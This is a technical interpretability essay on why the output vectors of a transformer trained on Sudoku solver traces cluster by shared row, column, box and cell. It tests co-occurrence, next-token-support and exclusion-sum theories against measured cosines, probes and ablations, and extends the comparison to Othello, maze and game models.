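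*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that words can have similar vectors without occurring together. The vectors for the twelve months form a circle. After the researchers deleted every sentence that mentioned two months, vectors with a moderate number of dimensions still formed a circle. This happened because many other words depend on the season, and those words linked the months to one another.

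Their theory covers simple word-vector models such as Word2Vec, and starts from a table that compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

M(i, j) = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

An entry in the table is 0 if two words co-occur as often as chance predicts and −2 if they never co-occur. The word vectors come from the table's eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute value. Because taking the absolute value removes the eigenvalues' signs, two words that both fail to co-occur with the same other words can have similar vectors, even if they also never co-occur with each other.

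We can apply this formula to Sudoku by treating each solved grid as one sentence. Rivals get an entry of −2, and we can work out the other frequencies from the symmetry of the rules. For example, if row 3, column 5 holds a 9, the 9 in the box to its right is equally likely to be in any of six cells. Each cell then has a 1/6 probability of holding the 9 instead of the usual 1/9, which gives an entry of 0.4.

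With enough dimensions for every eigenvector, the formula gives a mean cosine of 0.13 for two digits in the same cell (0.22 measured), 0.08 for the same digit in the same row but different boxes (0.20 measured), and −0.02 for the same digit in cells that share only a box (0.07 measured). Information about which placements occur in the same grids is therefore enough to produce some of the pattern, without any ability to solve puzzles. But the formula's similarities are too low, and the one for boxes has the wrong sign.

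### Which tokens can come next

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, derive output vectors directly from next-token prediction. They list every distinct context in the training text and build a support matrix S, with a row for each token and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows that context and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's average gives the centred support matrix:

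S̃ = (I − 11ᵀ/V) S

Here V is the number of tokens, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. If s tokens can follow a context, that context's column has the entry 1 − s/V for each of those tokens and −s/V for all others (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025, *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*).

According to the theory, long training makes the logit gaps between possible tokens settle at values that give the right probabilities, while the gap between possible and impossible tokens keeps growing. The growing part of the logits eventually determines the directions of the vectors. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports data from ten language models that fit part of this prediction.

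Zhao and colleagues prove that the growing part is proportional to S̃ in a perfectly symmetric case, and find that S̃ is a good approximation in others. The dot products between output vectors are then proportional to

(S̃S̃ᵀ)^½,

and the researchers often use S̃S̃ᵀ itself as a cheaper substitute. Either way, two tokens should have similar vectors if they are possible in many of the same contexts.

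The theory matched the results from a four-layer transformer trained on about 400 contexts with a vocabulary of 104 words. Verbs such as "go", "eat" and "sing" had similar vectors, as did many adjectives. But in a larger test with about 100,000 contexts, the similarity matrix of the output vectors had no noticeable structure.

For Sudoku, suppose that k placements are possible in every context, that each placement is possible in n contexts, and that placements x and y are both possible in n(x, y) of them. The cheaper version then gives

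cos(x, y) = (n(x, y)/n − k/V) / (1 − k/V).

Rivals are never both valid deductions, so n(x, y) is 0. With k = 4 and 729 placements, the theory gives rivals a cosine of −0.006 and allowed pairs an average of −0.001. The square root shrinks these values but keeps their signs. The theory therefore appears to predict that rivals are the least similar pairs, but in the trained model they are the most similar.

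Guesses are an exception, because the solver picks at random among the cells with the fewest candidates, so rivals can both be possible next tokens. But guessing is not enough to explain the similarity within cells. If a cell has two candidates, each has only one of the eight other digits as an alternative. Even if every step were a guess between two digits, the mean cosine for placements in the same cell would be at most 1/8, or 0.125, compared with the measured 0.216.

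Taken literally, the theory predicts even less structure. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained on one trace per puzzle, so nearly every context occurs only once and has one recorded next token. If all tokens are equally common, every pair of output vectors should have the same cosine, −1/(V − 1), or about −0.001.

Three of the theory's assumptions fail for this model:

- **The loss reaches its minimum on the training text.** This would require the network to memorise which of several shuffled deductions came next. Instead, when two cells each have one candidate left, the model splits its probability roughly evenly between them. Allowing for this only brings back the calculation with four possible placements, in which rivals still have negative cosines.
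- **The vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens.** The Sudoku model has 576 dimensions and 734 tokens. Zhao and colleagues tried 64 dimensions with 104 tokens and found that training converged more slowly but the final states had a similar arrangement. This failure is therefore probably less important.
- **Every context can have any final state.** A real network has to compute its final states with the same weights for all puzzles, including new ones, so similar grids tend to get related final states.

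The last of these is the most likely reason for the mismatch. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a transformer on individual characters with contexts of different lengths. Contexts that ended in the same characters had similar final states on average, even when different characters could follow them. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether this happened because the network was too small or because the training got stuck.

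In the Sudoku model, a linear probe on the residual stream can detect whether each digit is present in each row, column and box, with perfect accuracy in the middle layers. If the final states are built from such facts, then in any grid where row 3 already has a 9, for instance, that fact would affect the logits of all nine placements of a 9 in that row.

### Adding up exclusions

Suppose that each placement already on the grid lowers the logits of its rivals, in proportion to the number of requirements they share. Let a(x) be the row of the constraint matrix for placement x, which has a 1 for each of the four requirements that x fulfils. Two placements x and y then share a(x) · a(y) requirements, so

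logit(y) = −k Σ a(x) · a(y) = (−k Σ a(x)) · a(y),

where the sums run over the placements x on the grid and k is now the strength of the effect. This already has the form f · g(y), with a final state f = −k Σ a(x) that records which requirements the grid has met. The output vector g(y) = a(y) is simply a row of the constraint matrix.

For example, a 9 in row 3, column 8 lowers the entry of f for "9 in row 3". The output vectors for a 9 in columns 5 and 6 of the same row both contain that entry, so both logits fall. Rival placements like these have similar output vectors because the same earlier moves exclude them, even though they are never both correct.

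Other pairs of f and g(y) give the same logits. Zhao and colleagues use a lemma that gives the pair with the smallest sum of squared entries. If a logit table L has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the output vectors in that solution have the dot products UΣUᵀ. If A is the constraint matrix and each context is a single earlier placement, the logit table is −kAAᵀ. The dot products of the output vectors are then kAAᵀ, which are the dot products of A's rows multiplied by k.

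The result also holds for whole grids if their filled cells are chosen at random from solved grids. A solved grid meets every requirement exactly once, so correlations between its placements add only a term that is the same for all tokens, which centring removes.

This explanation fits the measured cosines well, with a correlation of about 0.93, but both of its premises need testing. There is some evidence that past placements lower the logits of placements that conflict with them. When Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the output of each of three attention heads with its average, the logits of illegal placements in the row, column or box group that the head covered rose by 0.94 to 1.69. It is less clear why two shared requirements should lower a logit twice as much as one, since a single conflict already makes a placement illegal.

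If any conflict counts once, the logit table instead has a −k for every pair of rivals and for each placement with itself. The same least-norm solution gives different cosines:

| What the pair shares | Requirements added up | Each conflict counted once | Co-occurrence in solved grids | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Row and digit | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
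| Box and digit | 0.25 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Row, box and digit | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Row only | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Digit only | 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

Counting each conflict once explains two features that the constraint matrix does not explain. The box requirement becomes weak because four of the eight other cells in a box also share a row or column with the placement, so the row and column requirements already exclude them. Two cells that share both a row and a box are also more similar than would be expected from the separate row and box values.

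This version does worse on allowed pairs, though. It gives a cosine of 0.07 to two placements of the same digit that are in neighbouring boxes but share no row or column, which is one reason its overall correlation with the measured cosines is only about 0.8. An exact solution would also need all 729 dimensions, while the constraint matrix needs only 249. The model may do something between the two.

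Adding up exclusions also cannot solve a puzzle, because it rules out illegal placements but does not identify the correct one among those that remain. The network must take other steps too, and any step that raises all nine logits of a cell together would make the output vectors of those nine tokens more similar. This might be why tokens that share a cell have a slightly higher cosine than tokens that share a row or column.

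Jiang and colleagues offer a related explanation, in which each token combines several concepts. They prove that, if the final states stay fixed, gradient descent on a simplified loss makes the vector differences for one concept parallel, whatever the other concepts are. To fit the published cosines, the concepts would have to be closer to "9 in row 3" than to "9", because the difference between the vectors for a 9 and a 4 does not point the same way in every cell. Two such differences have a cosine of about 0.51 for cells that share a row and a box, 0.28 for cells that share only a row, and −0.03 for unrelated cells.

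### The role of weight decay

The derivation assumes that training favours the smallest vectors, and weight decay could be the reason it does. In Zhao and colleagues' model, penalising the squared entries of the output vectors and the final states is equivalent to penalising the sum of the singular values of the logit table.

In a real transformer, weight decay affects the final states only indirectly, so the lemma is a guide to what training might do rather than a proof. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained for about 31,600 steps on batches of 512 traces, with a weight decay of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.001. If the decay applied to the output table and the learning rate fell to zero by the end, any part of the initial output vectors that the training updates did not maintain would have shrunk to about a fifth of its original length.

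The cosines also suggest that little of the vectors' random starting values remains. Among placements that share nothing, the cosines have a standard deviation of only 0.0074. It would be larger if random remnants made up more than about 1.6% of each vector's squared length. Language models can differ in this. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that input vectors start out nearly perpendicular and that training largely preserves this.

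### Symmetry

Swapping all the 4s and 9s in a valid Sudoku leaves it valid, as does reordering the rows within a band. If the puzzle collection isn't biased toward particular digits or rows, making the same change to every trace produces an equally likely training set. The random starting vectors are also drawn from the same distribution for every token. So when such a change turns one pair of placements into another, the two pairs must have the same cosine on average over many training runs.

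Pairs in the same class have equal average cosines whatever the network learns. An untrained network has an average cosine of zero for every pair, and a network that learned only which tokens tend to follow one another would also have equal averages within each class. A single run could still deviate from these averages, but in the Sudoku model the cosines within each class of rivals have a standard deviation of only 0.02 to 0.03.

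The near-identical values within each class are therefore weak evidence that the model learned the rules. Symmetry sorts the 265,356 pairs into 11 classes, so the correlation of 0.93 with the constraint matrix mostly reflects how well 11 averages agree. The sizes and signs of those averages need explaining, because symmetry would be equally compatible with negative cosines for all pairs of tokens that share a constraint.

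Karkada and colleagues find that how often two months occur together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. This symmetry alone implies that the months' vectors consist of waves around the calendar, and the actual frequencies determine only how large each wave is. In Sudoku, the symmetry also determines which patterns of placements are possible, and training determines how strong each pattern is.

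### Lack of room

A simpler explanation is that 729 vectors cannot all be perpendicular in 576 dimensions, so some have to overlap. We can calculate how much. The eigenvalues of the similarity matrix add up to 729, and at most 576 of them can be non-zero. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all squared cosines, and it is smallest when those 576 eigenvalues are equal:

576 × (729/576)² = 729²/576 ≈ 923

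Dividing this by 729 gives 1.27 per token. A token's cosine with itself accounts for 1 of that, so its squared cosines with all the other tokens must sum to at least 0.27 on average.

In the Sudoku model, this sum is 1.58, almost six times the minimum. Even if all the unavoidable overlap were with a placement's 28 rivals, their cosines would only need a magnitude of about 0.1, but the measured cosines are typically about 0.23. Lack of room also does not explain why the overlap is with rivals, or why their cosines are positive, since negative cosines of the same magnitude would add just as much to the sum.

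### Experiments that could separate the explanations

In a model with 729 or more dimensions, the placement vectors could all be perpendicular. If their cosines stayed near 0.2 in a model with 1,152 dimensions, a shortage of dimensions could not be the cause. A model with fewer than 249 dimensions could not reproduce the constraint matrix, so the similarities between its vectors should change.

In a Latin square, which has no boxes, the rows, columns and digits can exchange roles without breaking the rules. So if the vectors reflect only the rules, two placements should have equally similar vectors whether they share a cell, a row and digit, or a column and digit. Their cosine would be 0.33 if shared requirements add up and 0.17 if each conflict counts once. The solver breaks this symmetry because it fills cells with only one candidate before it looks for digits with only one possible place.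 A higher cosine for placements that share a cell would therefore be evidence that the vectors also reflect the solver's method.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis argue, from a simplified model with a squared loss, that networks learn patterns with larger singular values first. If exclusions add up, the logit table is −kAAᵀ. Apart from the pattern in which all tokens are equal, its largest singular value is 27k, for patterns that depend only on the digit, the band or the stack. The value is 18k for patterns that combine the digit with the band or stack, and 9k for those that separate a 9 in row 3 from a 9 in row 2. All the 9s should therefore have similar output vectors early in training, and later only 9s that share a row, column or box should. If checkpoints show the final pattern appearing without this early stage, either exclusions don't add up or the predicted order of learning is wrong.

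Researchers could also train a model on random legal moves, so that any legal placement may come next, whether or not it leads to a solution. Rivals could then often follow the same context, so their cosines in the support matrix would be positive, unlike those for the solver's deductions. If the two kinds of text produced similar output vectors, the exact set of possible next tokens could not be the main cause.

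## How the network uses the directions that output vectors share

When several output vectors point partly in the same direction, a layer can raise or lower all their logits by adding a single vector to the residual stream. Kniazev and Fijalkow found components that do this in their Sudoku model. Neurons in the last layer raise the logits of all nine placements in a cell together, and attention heads in earlier layers lower the logits of a digit across a whole row, column or box.

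### Moving nine logits with one vector

If some part of the network adds a vector w to the final state, the logit of placement y changes by w · g(y), leaving normalisation aside. The shortest w that raises the nine placements of a cell equally points along the average of their output vectors. The longer that average is, the shorter w can be. For output vectors of length 1:

| Mean cosine between the nine vectors | Length of their average | Length of w that raises all nine logits by 3 |
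|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.15 | 20 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 9 |
| 0.216 (measured) | 0.55 | 5.5 |

So a neuron could raise nine placements together even if their output vectors were perpendicular to each other, but it would need larger weights, which weight decay penalises.

The same calculation works for the nine placements of a digit in one row, column or box. Their average vectors have lengths of 0.57, 0.57 and 0.55 respectively, so the network can lower the scores for a 9 throughout a box almost as easily as throughout a row. The vectors for two 9s that share only a box have a mean cosine of 0.07, but the mean is about 0.37 for pairs that also share a row or column, which keeps the box average nearly as long as the other two.

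### What the probes read

Kniazev and Fijalkow trained linear probes on the residual stream at the end-of-clues marker, before the model's first move, with probes after each layer. They used 5,120 puzzles to fit the probes and 1,280 to test them.

One family of 243 probes detects whether a given digit is already present in a given row, column or box, and is almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. Probes for the digit in a given cell are less accurate. They rank a true statement above a false one about 98% of the time but identify the right digit in only about 80% of cases.

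The second task is harder if the network mainly keeps track of rows, columns and boxes. Suppose, for example, that row 3, column 5 holds a 4, and that there are 9s in row 3, column 8; row 6, column 5; and row 2, column 4. Then the row, column and box of the first cell all contain both a 4 and a 9, and these facts alone don't determine which of the two digits is in the cell.

Three facts, one each for the row, the column and the box, determine the candidates of an empty cell, and a candidate probe only has to add them up. The 729 candidate probes are perfect in the middle layers but become much worse after layer 8.

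Probes trained at the end-of-clues marker also work later in the trace, but their probabilities become too high. This happens because a digit is a candidate in about 40% of cases at the start but only about 10% after 30 steps, while the probe's constant b does not change. In layers 4 to 7, the probes still rank true candidates above false ones.

Kniazev's post describes a preliminary case in which the probes seem to detect more than the state of the grid. The model guessed a 5 in row 6, column 7, reached a contradiction and retracted the guess. At the next guess marker, the probe for a 5 in column 7 classified the digit as impossible, although the grid was back to its state before the guess. Once the model placed a 1 in the cell instead, the same probe classified 5 as possible again. The direction may have briefly kept the model from repeating the failed guess.

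### Removing a fact from the residual stream

An accurate probe does not prove that the network uses the information it detects. *HeadEdit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that many different sets of directions in an ordinary language model's final state could be used to predict its behaviour, but effective control depended on which directions were changed.

Kniazev and Fijalkow subtracted the probe direction for a digit in a row, column or box from the residual stream and let the remaining layers run as usual. Subtracting the direction at layer 4 lowered the average logit of the model's originally preferred placement from 16.8 to −7.9, and the model preferred a different placement in 99.7% of runs.

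The effect is largest at layers 3 and 4, and the logit still falls by 19.2 at layer 7. This fits the probe results, since the facts about rows, columns and boxes are complete from about layer 4. But the logit also falls by 8.7 at layer 1, where those facts are not yet complete, so some of the effect may come simply from disturbing the network. Subtracting a random direction of the same length would show how much.

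The new preferred placement was legal on the original grid in 73% of runs at layer 4, but in only 60% at layer 6. If the subtraction only ruled out one move, the model should nearly always have switched to another legal one. The experiment is good evidence that the directions affect the model's moves, but weaker evidence that each direction encodes only the fact its probe reads.

### Attention heads that lower illegal placements

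In the middle layers of the Sudoku model, some attention heads draw mostly on clues from one part of the grid. One head in layer 4, for example, draws mostly on clues from columns 4 to 6.

To find out what such a head does to the logits, Kniazev and Fijalkow used direct logit attribution. Because the final state is a sum of contributions, each logit is a sum as well:

logit(y) = Σ c · g(y), where the sum runs over all contributions c.

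Direct logit attribution takes the term for one contribution and ignores the rest. It treats the final normalisation as a fixed scaling.

The researchers took a head that covers columns 4 to 6 and averaged its contributions to the logits separately for puzzles with and without a given digit in a column. When column 5 has a 9, the head lowers the logits of 9s throughout that column and slightly raises those in the two neighbouring columns. When column 5 has no 9, the head raises the logits of 9s there. Other heads do the same for rows, boxes, or groups of three rows.

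Next, they ablated three heads. They replaced each head's output at the end-of-clues marker with its average over 1,280 puzzles, so that the output no longer depended on the puzzle, and measured the logits of placements that repeated a digit. As a control, they measured the logits of such placements in a part of the grid that the head does not cover.

| Head | What it covers | Change in illegal placements there | Change in the control |
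|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | centre box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Raising an illegal placement's logit by 0.94 makes it 2.6 times as likely relative to a move whose logit stays the same, and raising it by 1.69 makes it 5.4 times as likely. These changes are modest compared with the logits of good moves, which are around 17, and other parts of the network probably also help prevent illegal moves.

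The head for the centre box has the smallest effect of the three. With only one head of each kind, this is weak evidence that the model applies the box rule less strictly.

### Neurons that choose the cell

The last layer has an attention step followed by a block of neurons. Kniazev and Fijalkow looked at the network just before this block, in positions with at least one naked single, a cell where only one digit is still possible. They multiplied the residual stream by the output vectors as if the network ended there, a method called the logit lens. The correct digit already had the highest logit of the nine digits for the naked single's cell in 98.77% of about 1.07 million cases.

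*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that the logit lens can mislead by systematically favouring certain tokens until the very end of a network. This bias is unlikely to explain the result here, because the correct digit differs from puzzle to puzzle and a fixed preference would often give the wrong one.

To find out how the model then chooses a cell, the researchers took each neuron's average activation when a cell had exactly one candidate and subtracted the neuron's highest average for any other number of candidates. The difference was close to zero for almost every combination of neuron and cell, but 91 neurons had a difference above 3 for some cell. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and ten have two.

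Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. By direct logit attribution, the vectors of these 91 neurons raise the logits of the nine placements in their own cell by 3.00 on average, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 between digits. They change the logits of placements in other cells by about −0.02.

Adding the same amount to all nine of a cell's logits makes the network more likely to choose that cell, but does not affect the choice between the digits. In the invented example below, cell A has one candidate, 8, and cell B has two, one of which is 5. The neuron for cell A adds 11 to each of that cell's logits.

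| Placement | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in cell A | 4 | 27% | 15 | 99.9% |
| 3 in cell A (illegal) | −3 | 0.02% | 8 | 0.09% |
| 5 in cell B | 5 | 73% | 5 | 0.005% |

The 8 is still about 1,100 times as likely as the 3. The illegal 3 is also now more likely than the legal 5 in the other cell. Similarly, Kniazev noticed in a real puzzle that when the model was almost certain of an 8 in row 2, column 6, many of the next most likely placements were other digits in the same cell.

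Earlier layers have already ranked the digits, so one neuron can serve all nine placements of a cell. The whole grid could then be covered by 81 neurons, instead of the 729 needed if each placement had its own.

Kniazev and Fijalkow also ablated these neurons in 1,000 positions with two naked singles. They took the neuron or neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill and replaced their activation with an average value. The correct digit's logit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit of the other naked single rose by 0.66.

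The fall of 11.4 is much larger than 3.00, probably because the 3.00 is calculated from the neuron's weights alone, which is equivalent to assuming an activation of 1. An activation of about 4 would explain the difference, and is plausible given the cutoff of 3. The small rise for the other cell may come from the final normalisation, which divides the state by its overall size. Removing the neuron's large contribution makes the state smaller, so the other contributions are divided by a smaller number and end up larger.

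### Internal and output geometry

The candidate probes give directions inside the network that can be compared with the output vectors. Both sets have one vector for each of the 729 combinations of cell and digit. The table compares vectors for the same digit in two different cells.

| What the two cells share | Candidate probes, layer 6 | Output vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Row and box | 0.65 | 0.36 |
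| Column and box | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Row only | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Column only | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Box only | 0.34 | 0.07 |

The probe values are almost exactly what we would expect if each probe were the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, one each for the digit's presence in the row, the column and the box. The probes for two cells would then have a cosine of 1/3 if the cells shared only one of these three units, and 2/3 if they shared two.

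For output vectors, the constraint matrix gives 1/4 and 1/2 because it also includes the cell requirement. This explains part of the difference between 0.34 and 0.20 for rows, but not why the value for boxes falls to 0.07.

Someone who looked only at the output vectors would therefore underestimate how well the model has learned the box rule. In layer 3, the candidate probes for cells that share only a box are more alike (0.56) than those for cells that share only a row (0.39).

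The equal values for rows and boxes at layer 6 don't show that the network treats the two rules as equally important. Researchers fit a probe to answers they supply, and the definition of a candidate treats rows, columns and boxes alike. If a network stored the three kinds of fact in separate directions, the probes would tend to weight them equally even if the network used the box facts less. Also, when a probe can separate the examples perfectly, many slightly different directions work equally well, and the fitting method determines which one the researchers get.

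An output vector's score for a placement must also depend on more than whether the placement is legal. Early in a puzzle, a cell may have four candidates. A candidate probe should accept all four, but the model should give a high logit only to a placement that the solver could make next.

The probes at layer 6 read a state that two more layers will change. After layer 8, candidate probes for cells that share only a box still have a cosine of 0.33, so the low value for boxes seems to be specific to the output vectors. But the probes are much less accurate after layer 8, which makes their directions less reliable.

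### The circularity in direct logit attribution

In direct logit attribution, a contribution that affects one placement usually also affects placements with similar output vectors. Finding that heads and neurons act on whole rows or cells is therefore not fully independent of finding that the output vectors group by row and cell.

Suppose a naked-single neuron added a vector exactly along the average of its cell's nine output vectors, and this raised the nine logits by 3. Based on the published cosines, the logits in other cells would change by between −0.03 and +0.12, and by almost zero on average. The neuron's tiny effect on other cells therefore largely follows from the near-zero cosines in the output table.

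The neuron affects the digits within the cell evenly, so it isn't adding a vector along the output vector for a 9 alone. If it were, raising the logit for the 9 by 3 would raise the logits for the other eight digits by only about 0.65 each.

The head for columns 4 to 6 provides another check. If a head lowered the 9s in column 5 by adding a vector along the average of their output vectors, overlap between output vectors would also lower the 9s in columns 4 and 6, by about 13% as much. In the measurements, the 9s in columns 4 and 6 rose slightly, so overlap cannot have caused the rise. It may come partly from averaging over puzzles in which those columns still lacked a 9.

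Overlap doesn't force a component to affect related tokens, either. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, derive the best way to change one token's logit while disturbing the others as little as possible. (Their "output vectors" are the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream, not the vectors of tokens.) Let G be the matrix whose columns are the tokens' output vectors. To change the logit of token s by δ, the least-squares solution adds

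δ (GGᵀ)⁻¹ g(s),

which achieves a fraction g(s) · (GGᵀ)⁻¹ g(s) of the requested change. Added over all tokens, these fractions equal the number of dimensions, provided that the output vectors span them all. In the Sudoku model the average would therefore be 576/734, or 78%. A neuron could raise a single placement with fairly little effect on the rest, so the even rise across nine placements reflects something that the neurons learned.

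Another weakness of direct logit attribution is that it ignores later layers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) notes that if a component works mainly through a later head, multiplying its contribution directly by the output vectors measures only a side effect. The method can also miss a component altogether. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that a head can get a low score because its contribution starts to favour the answer only after a later block of neurons has transformed it.

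In practice the error can be small. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) repeated its direct readings with path patching, which swaps a component's contribution along one chosen route and runs the network again. The patterns were the same and only the sizes differed. In the Sudoku model, direct readings are safest for the naked-single neurons, because only the final normalisation comes between them and the logits. The heads in layers 4 to 6 have several layers after them, so ablations, which include the effects of all later layers, are stronger evidence than direct readings there.

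Ablations still measure logits, so they do not remove the overlap between output vectors. Several other results avoid it completely because they do not involve the output vectors. The probes use labels taken from the grid, the attention weights show which clues a head draws on, and the neurons' activations depend on how many candidates a cell has. Ranking the nine digits within a cell avoids part of the problem, because comparing the digits' logits cancels whatever their output vectors have in common.

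### Editing the output vectors themselves

All of Kniazev and Fijalkow's interventions change the residual stream, the heads or the neurons, and leave the output vectors unchanged. Researchers have edited the output vectors of ordinary language models, but not to test shared directions.

Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, found a direction in the output table that tracks how likely a token is on average. They moved single tokens' output vectors along this direction to make each token up to 20 times more or less likely. For ten random tokens in GPT-2, the new probability was typically within a factor of about 1.2 of the target, and the probabilities of other tokens relative to one another hardly changed. In the larger GPT2-XL, the edits were off by a factor of about 1.9. Each of these models uses a single table for both input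 and output, so the edits also changed how the network read those tokens, but the method also worked in GPT-J, which has separate tables.

He and colleagues' method can be described as a temporary edit of the whole output table. It takes a few perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix V, and weakens or reverses them in the final state:

f′ = (I − αVVᵀ) f

In the model Qwen3-4B, applying a matrix to the final state reduced unnecessary tool calls from 97.8% to 52.9% and raised the share of correct decisions about tools from 57.0% to 66.1%. Applying the same matrix to every output vector instead would give exactly the same logits, so this edit cannot separate the role of the output vectors from that of the final state.

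Editing a vector along one direction can also have side effects along similar directions. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) shifted the stored vectors of words that appeared in a prompt. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to describe winter as kind. Across many such pairs of qualities, the side effects were proportional to the cosine between the two directions. These edits changed how the models processed words in the prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about output vectors.

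In the Sudoku model, one could subtract the average of a cell's nine output vectors from each of the nine. The digits' relative probabilities would stay the same, but their logits would average zero at every step, so the cell's neuron could no longer raise all nine together. If the model still filled the cell at the right time, it would have to be relying on the correct digit's lead over the other eight.

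That edit would test whether the trained network depends on the shared direction. To test whether similar output vectors help a network learn Sudoku, one could train a new model with fixed, random output vectors and compare its accuracy and the size of its neurons' weights with the original's.

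## Vectors for squares and moves in Othello, chess, mazes and tic-tac-toe

The rules of Sudoku determine in advance which placements exclude each other, so one can predict which output vectors should be similar. The rules of other games do not always do this. Research on these games has also studied several kinds of vector, including input vectors, probe directions and vectors made from move counts, and similarity means something different for each.

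### Why Othello moves have no fixed requirements

In Othello, a player may place a disc on an empty square only if the new disc traps an unbroken line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The line can run along a row, column or diagonal. The trapped discs then turn to the player's colour.

A move to F2 is legal, for example, if the opponent has F3 and the player has F4. It is also legal if the opponent has F3 and F4 and the player has F5, or if the opponent has E2 and the player has D2. Each of the 60 squares has between 15 and 18 such patterns, any one of which makes a move there legal, for a total of 960.

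A Sudoku placement always meets the same four requirements. In Othello, however, a move to F2 may depend on F3 in one game and on E2 in another, though the token for F2 is the same in both.

No two Othello moves exclude each other either. Discs never leave the board, so playing F2 rules out a second move to F2, but every other empty square can still be filled later. A table of excluded pairs like the one for Sudoku would contain only zeros, so its correlation with the cosines would be undefined. The alternatives are to compare the vectors with distances on the board or with facts about the position that make a move legal.

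### What a move's two vectors line up with

Output vectors can be examined directly in one small Othello model, which plays on a 6×6 board with 32 squares available for moves. The model has eight layers, 256 dimensions and separate tables for input and output vectors. After training on 2 million random games, its top choice was a legal move 99.97% of the time.

The model's maker trained linear probes to read whether each square is empty and whether the disc on it belongs to the opponent or to the player about to move. He then computed the cosines between the probe directions, the input vectors and the output vectors.

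The output vector for A1 pointed partly along the directions for "A1 is empty", "the opponent has B2" and "the player has C3". Together these facts form the shortest diagonal pattern that makes A1 a legal move. The output vectors for other squares had the same structure.

A move's input vector pointed towards the squares that the move might capture. Discs on A1 and B2, for example, often have the same colour, so the probe directions for those squares are similar. But a move to B2 can never capture a disc on A1, because A1 is a corner, and the input vector for B2 did not point towards A1.

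In this model, a move's input vector reflects what the move does to the board, and its output vector reflects what makes the move legal. The two vectors were close to perpendicular, whereas they would be identical if the model used a single table for both.

The evidence consists of images from one model, with no random baseline. Cosines between random vectors in 256 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.06, so faint patterns in the images could be noise. The alignment also doesn't prove that the output vectors are where the network checks whether a move is legal. One neuron activates when F2 is empty, the opponent has F3 and the player has F4, and it then raises F2's logit. The directions for E3 and D4, which lie on a diagonal through F2, also overlap with F2's output vector. The neuron therefore adds a little of "the opponent has E3" and "the player has D4" to the residual stream,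 whether or not these are true. The model's maker suggests that this overlap explains why his board probes become less accurate after layer 5.

### Squares that are close on the board

In the full-size Othello model, the best measurements of geometry concern vectors that come from a probe. An ordinary linear probe needs 192 separate directions, one for each of the three possible contents of each of the 64 squares. The probe that Lee and colleagues trained gives each square s a vector r(s) and each of the three contents c a vector q(c), and scores a fact as

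score(s, c) = r(s)ᵀ B q(c),

where the matrix B is a linear function of the residual stream. With 52 entries per square and two per content, this probe read the board with 99% accuracy and needed 56,582 adjustable numbers instead of 98,304.

Training the probe on board contents did not require adjacent squares to have similar vectors. Yet about 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors r(s) were adjacent to it on the board. If the vectors were random, about 11% would be. The number of rows and columns between two squares accounted for 54% of the variance in the cosines, compared with two baselines:

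| What the probe trained on | Variance explained by board distance |
|---|---|
| The Othello model's internal states | 54% |
| Random codes for real board positions | 24% |
| Boards with a random content for every square | 3% |

The last baseline shows no board structure, because averaging the cosines by row and column gap would explain about 3% of the variance even in pure noise.

The 24% is more informative because the random codes contained no information about which squares were adjacent, so this part of the pattern must come from the positions themselves. Captures turn whole lines of discs to one colour, so the contents of neighbouring squares are related. The difference between 24% and 54% suggests that the network adds some board structure, although Lee and colleagues do not claim that it stores squares and colours separately.

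Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, BART, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and looked for spatial structure in them in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). They took the square a model ranked as its best next move and marked the three squares with the most similar embeddings. In the two examples they single out, each from a different model, the square with the most similar embedding was next to the chosen square on the board.

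They conclude that the models capture the spatial relations between squares, but two examples are weak evidence. At most eight of the other 59 squares are adjacent to any given square, so a nearest neighbour picked at random would be adjacent up to 14% of the time. Both examples would then show adjacent squares by chance up to 2% of the time, assuming nobody chose them after seeing the results. Counting how many of the 60 squares have an adjacent nearest neighbour in each of the seven models would be a much stronger test. They also don't specify whether the embeddings are input vectors, output vectors or something else.

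A similar result holds for the input vectors of a maze-solving model. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) gave each cell of a square grid its own token. Each training example lists the open connections between neighbouring cells, then the start and the target, then the shortest path between them, cell by cell. In a model with about 1.2 million parameters, the distance between two cells' input vectors increased with the number of steps between the cells, but only for cells close together.

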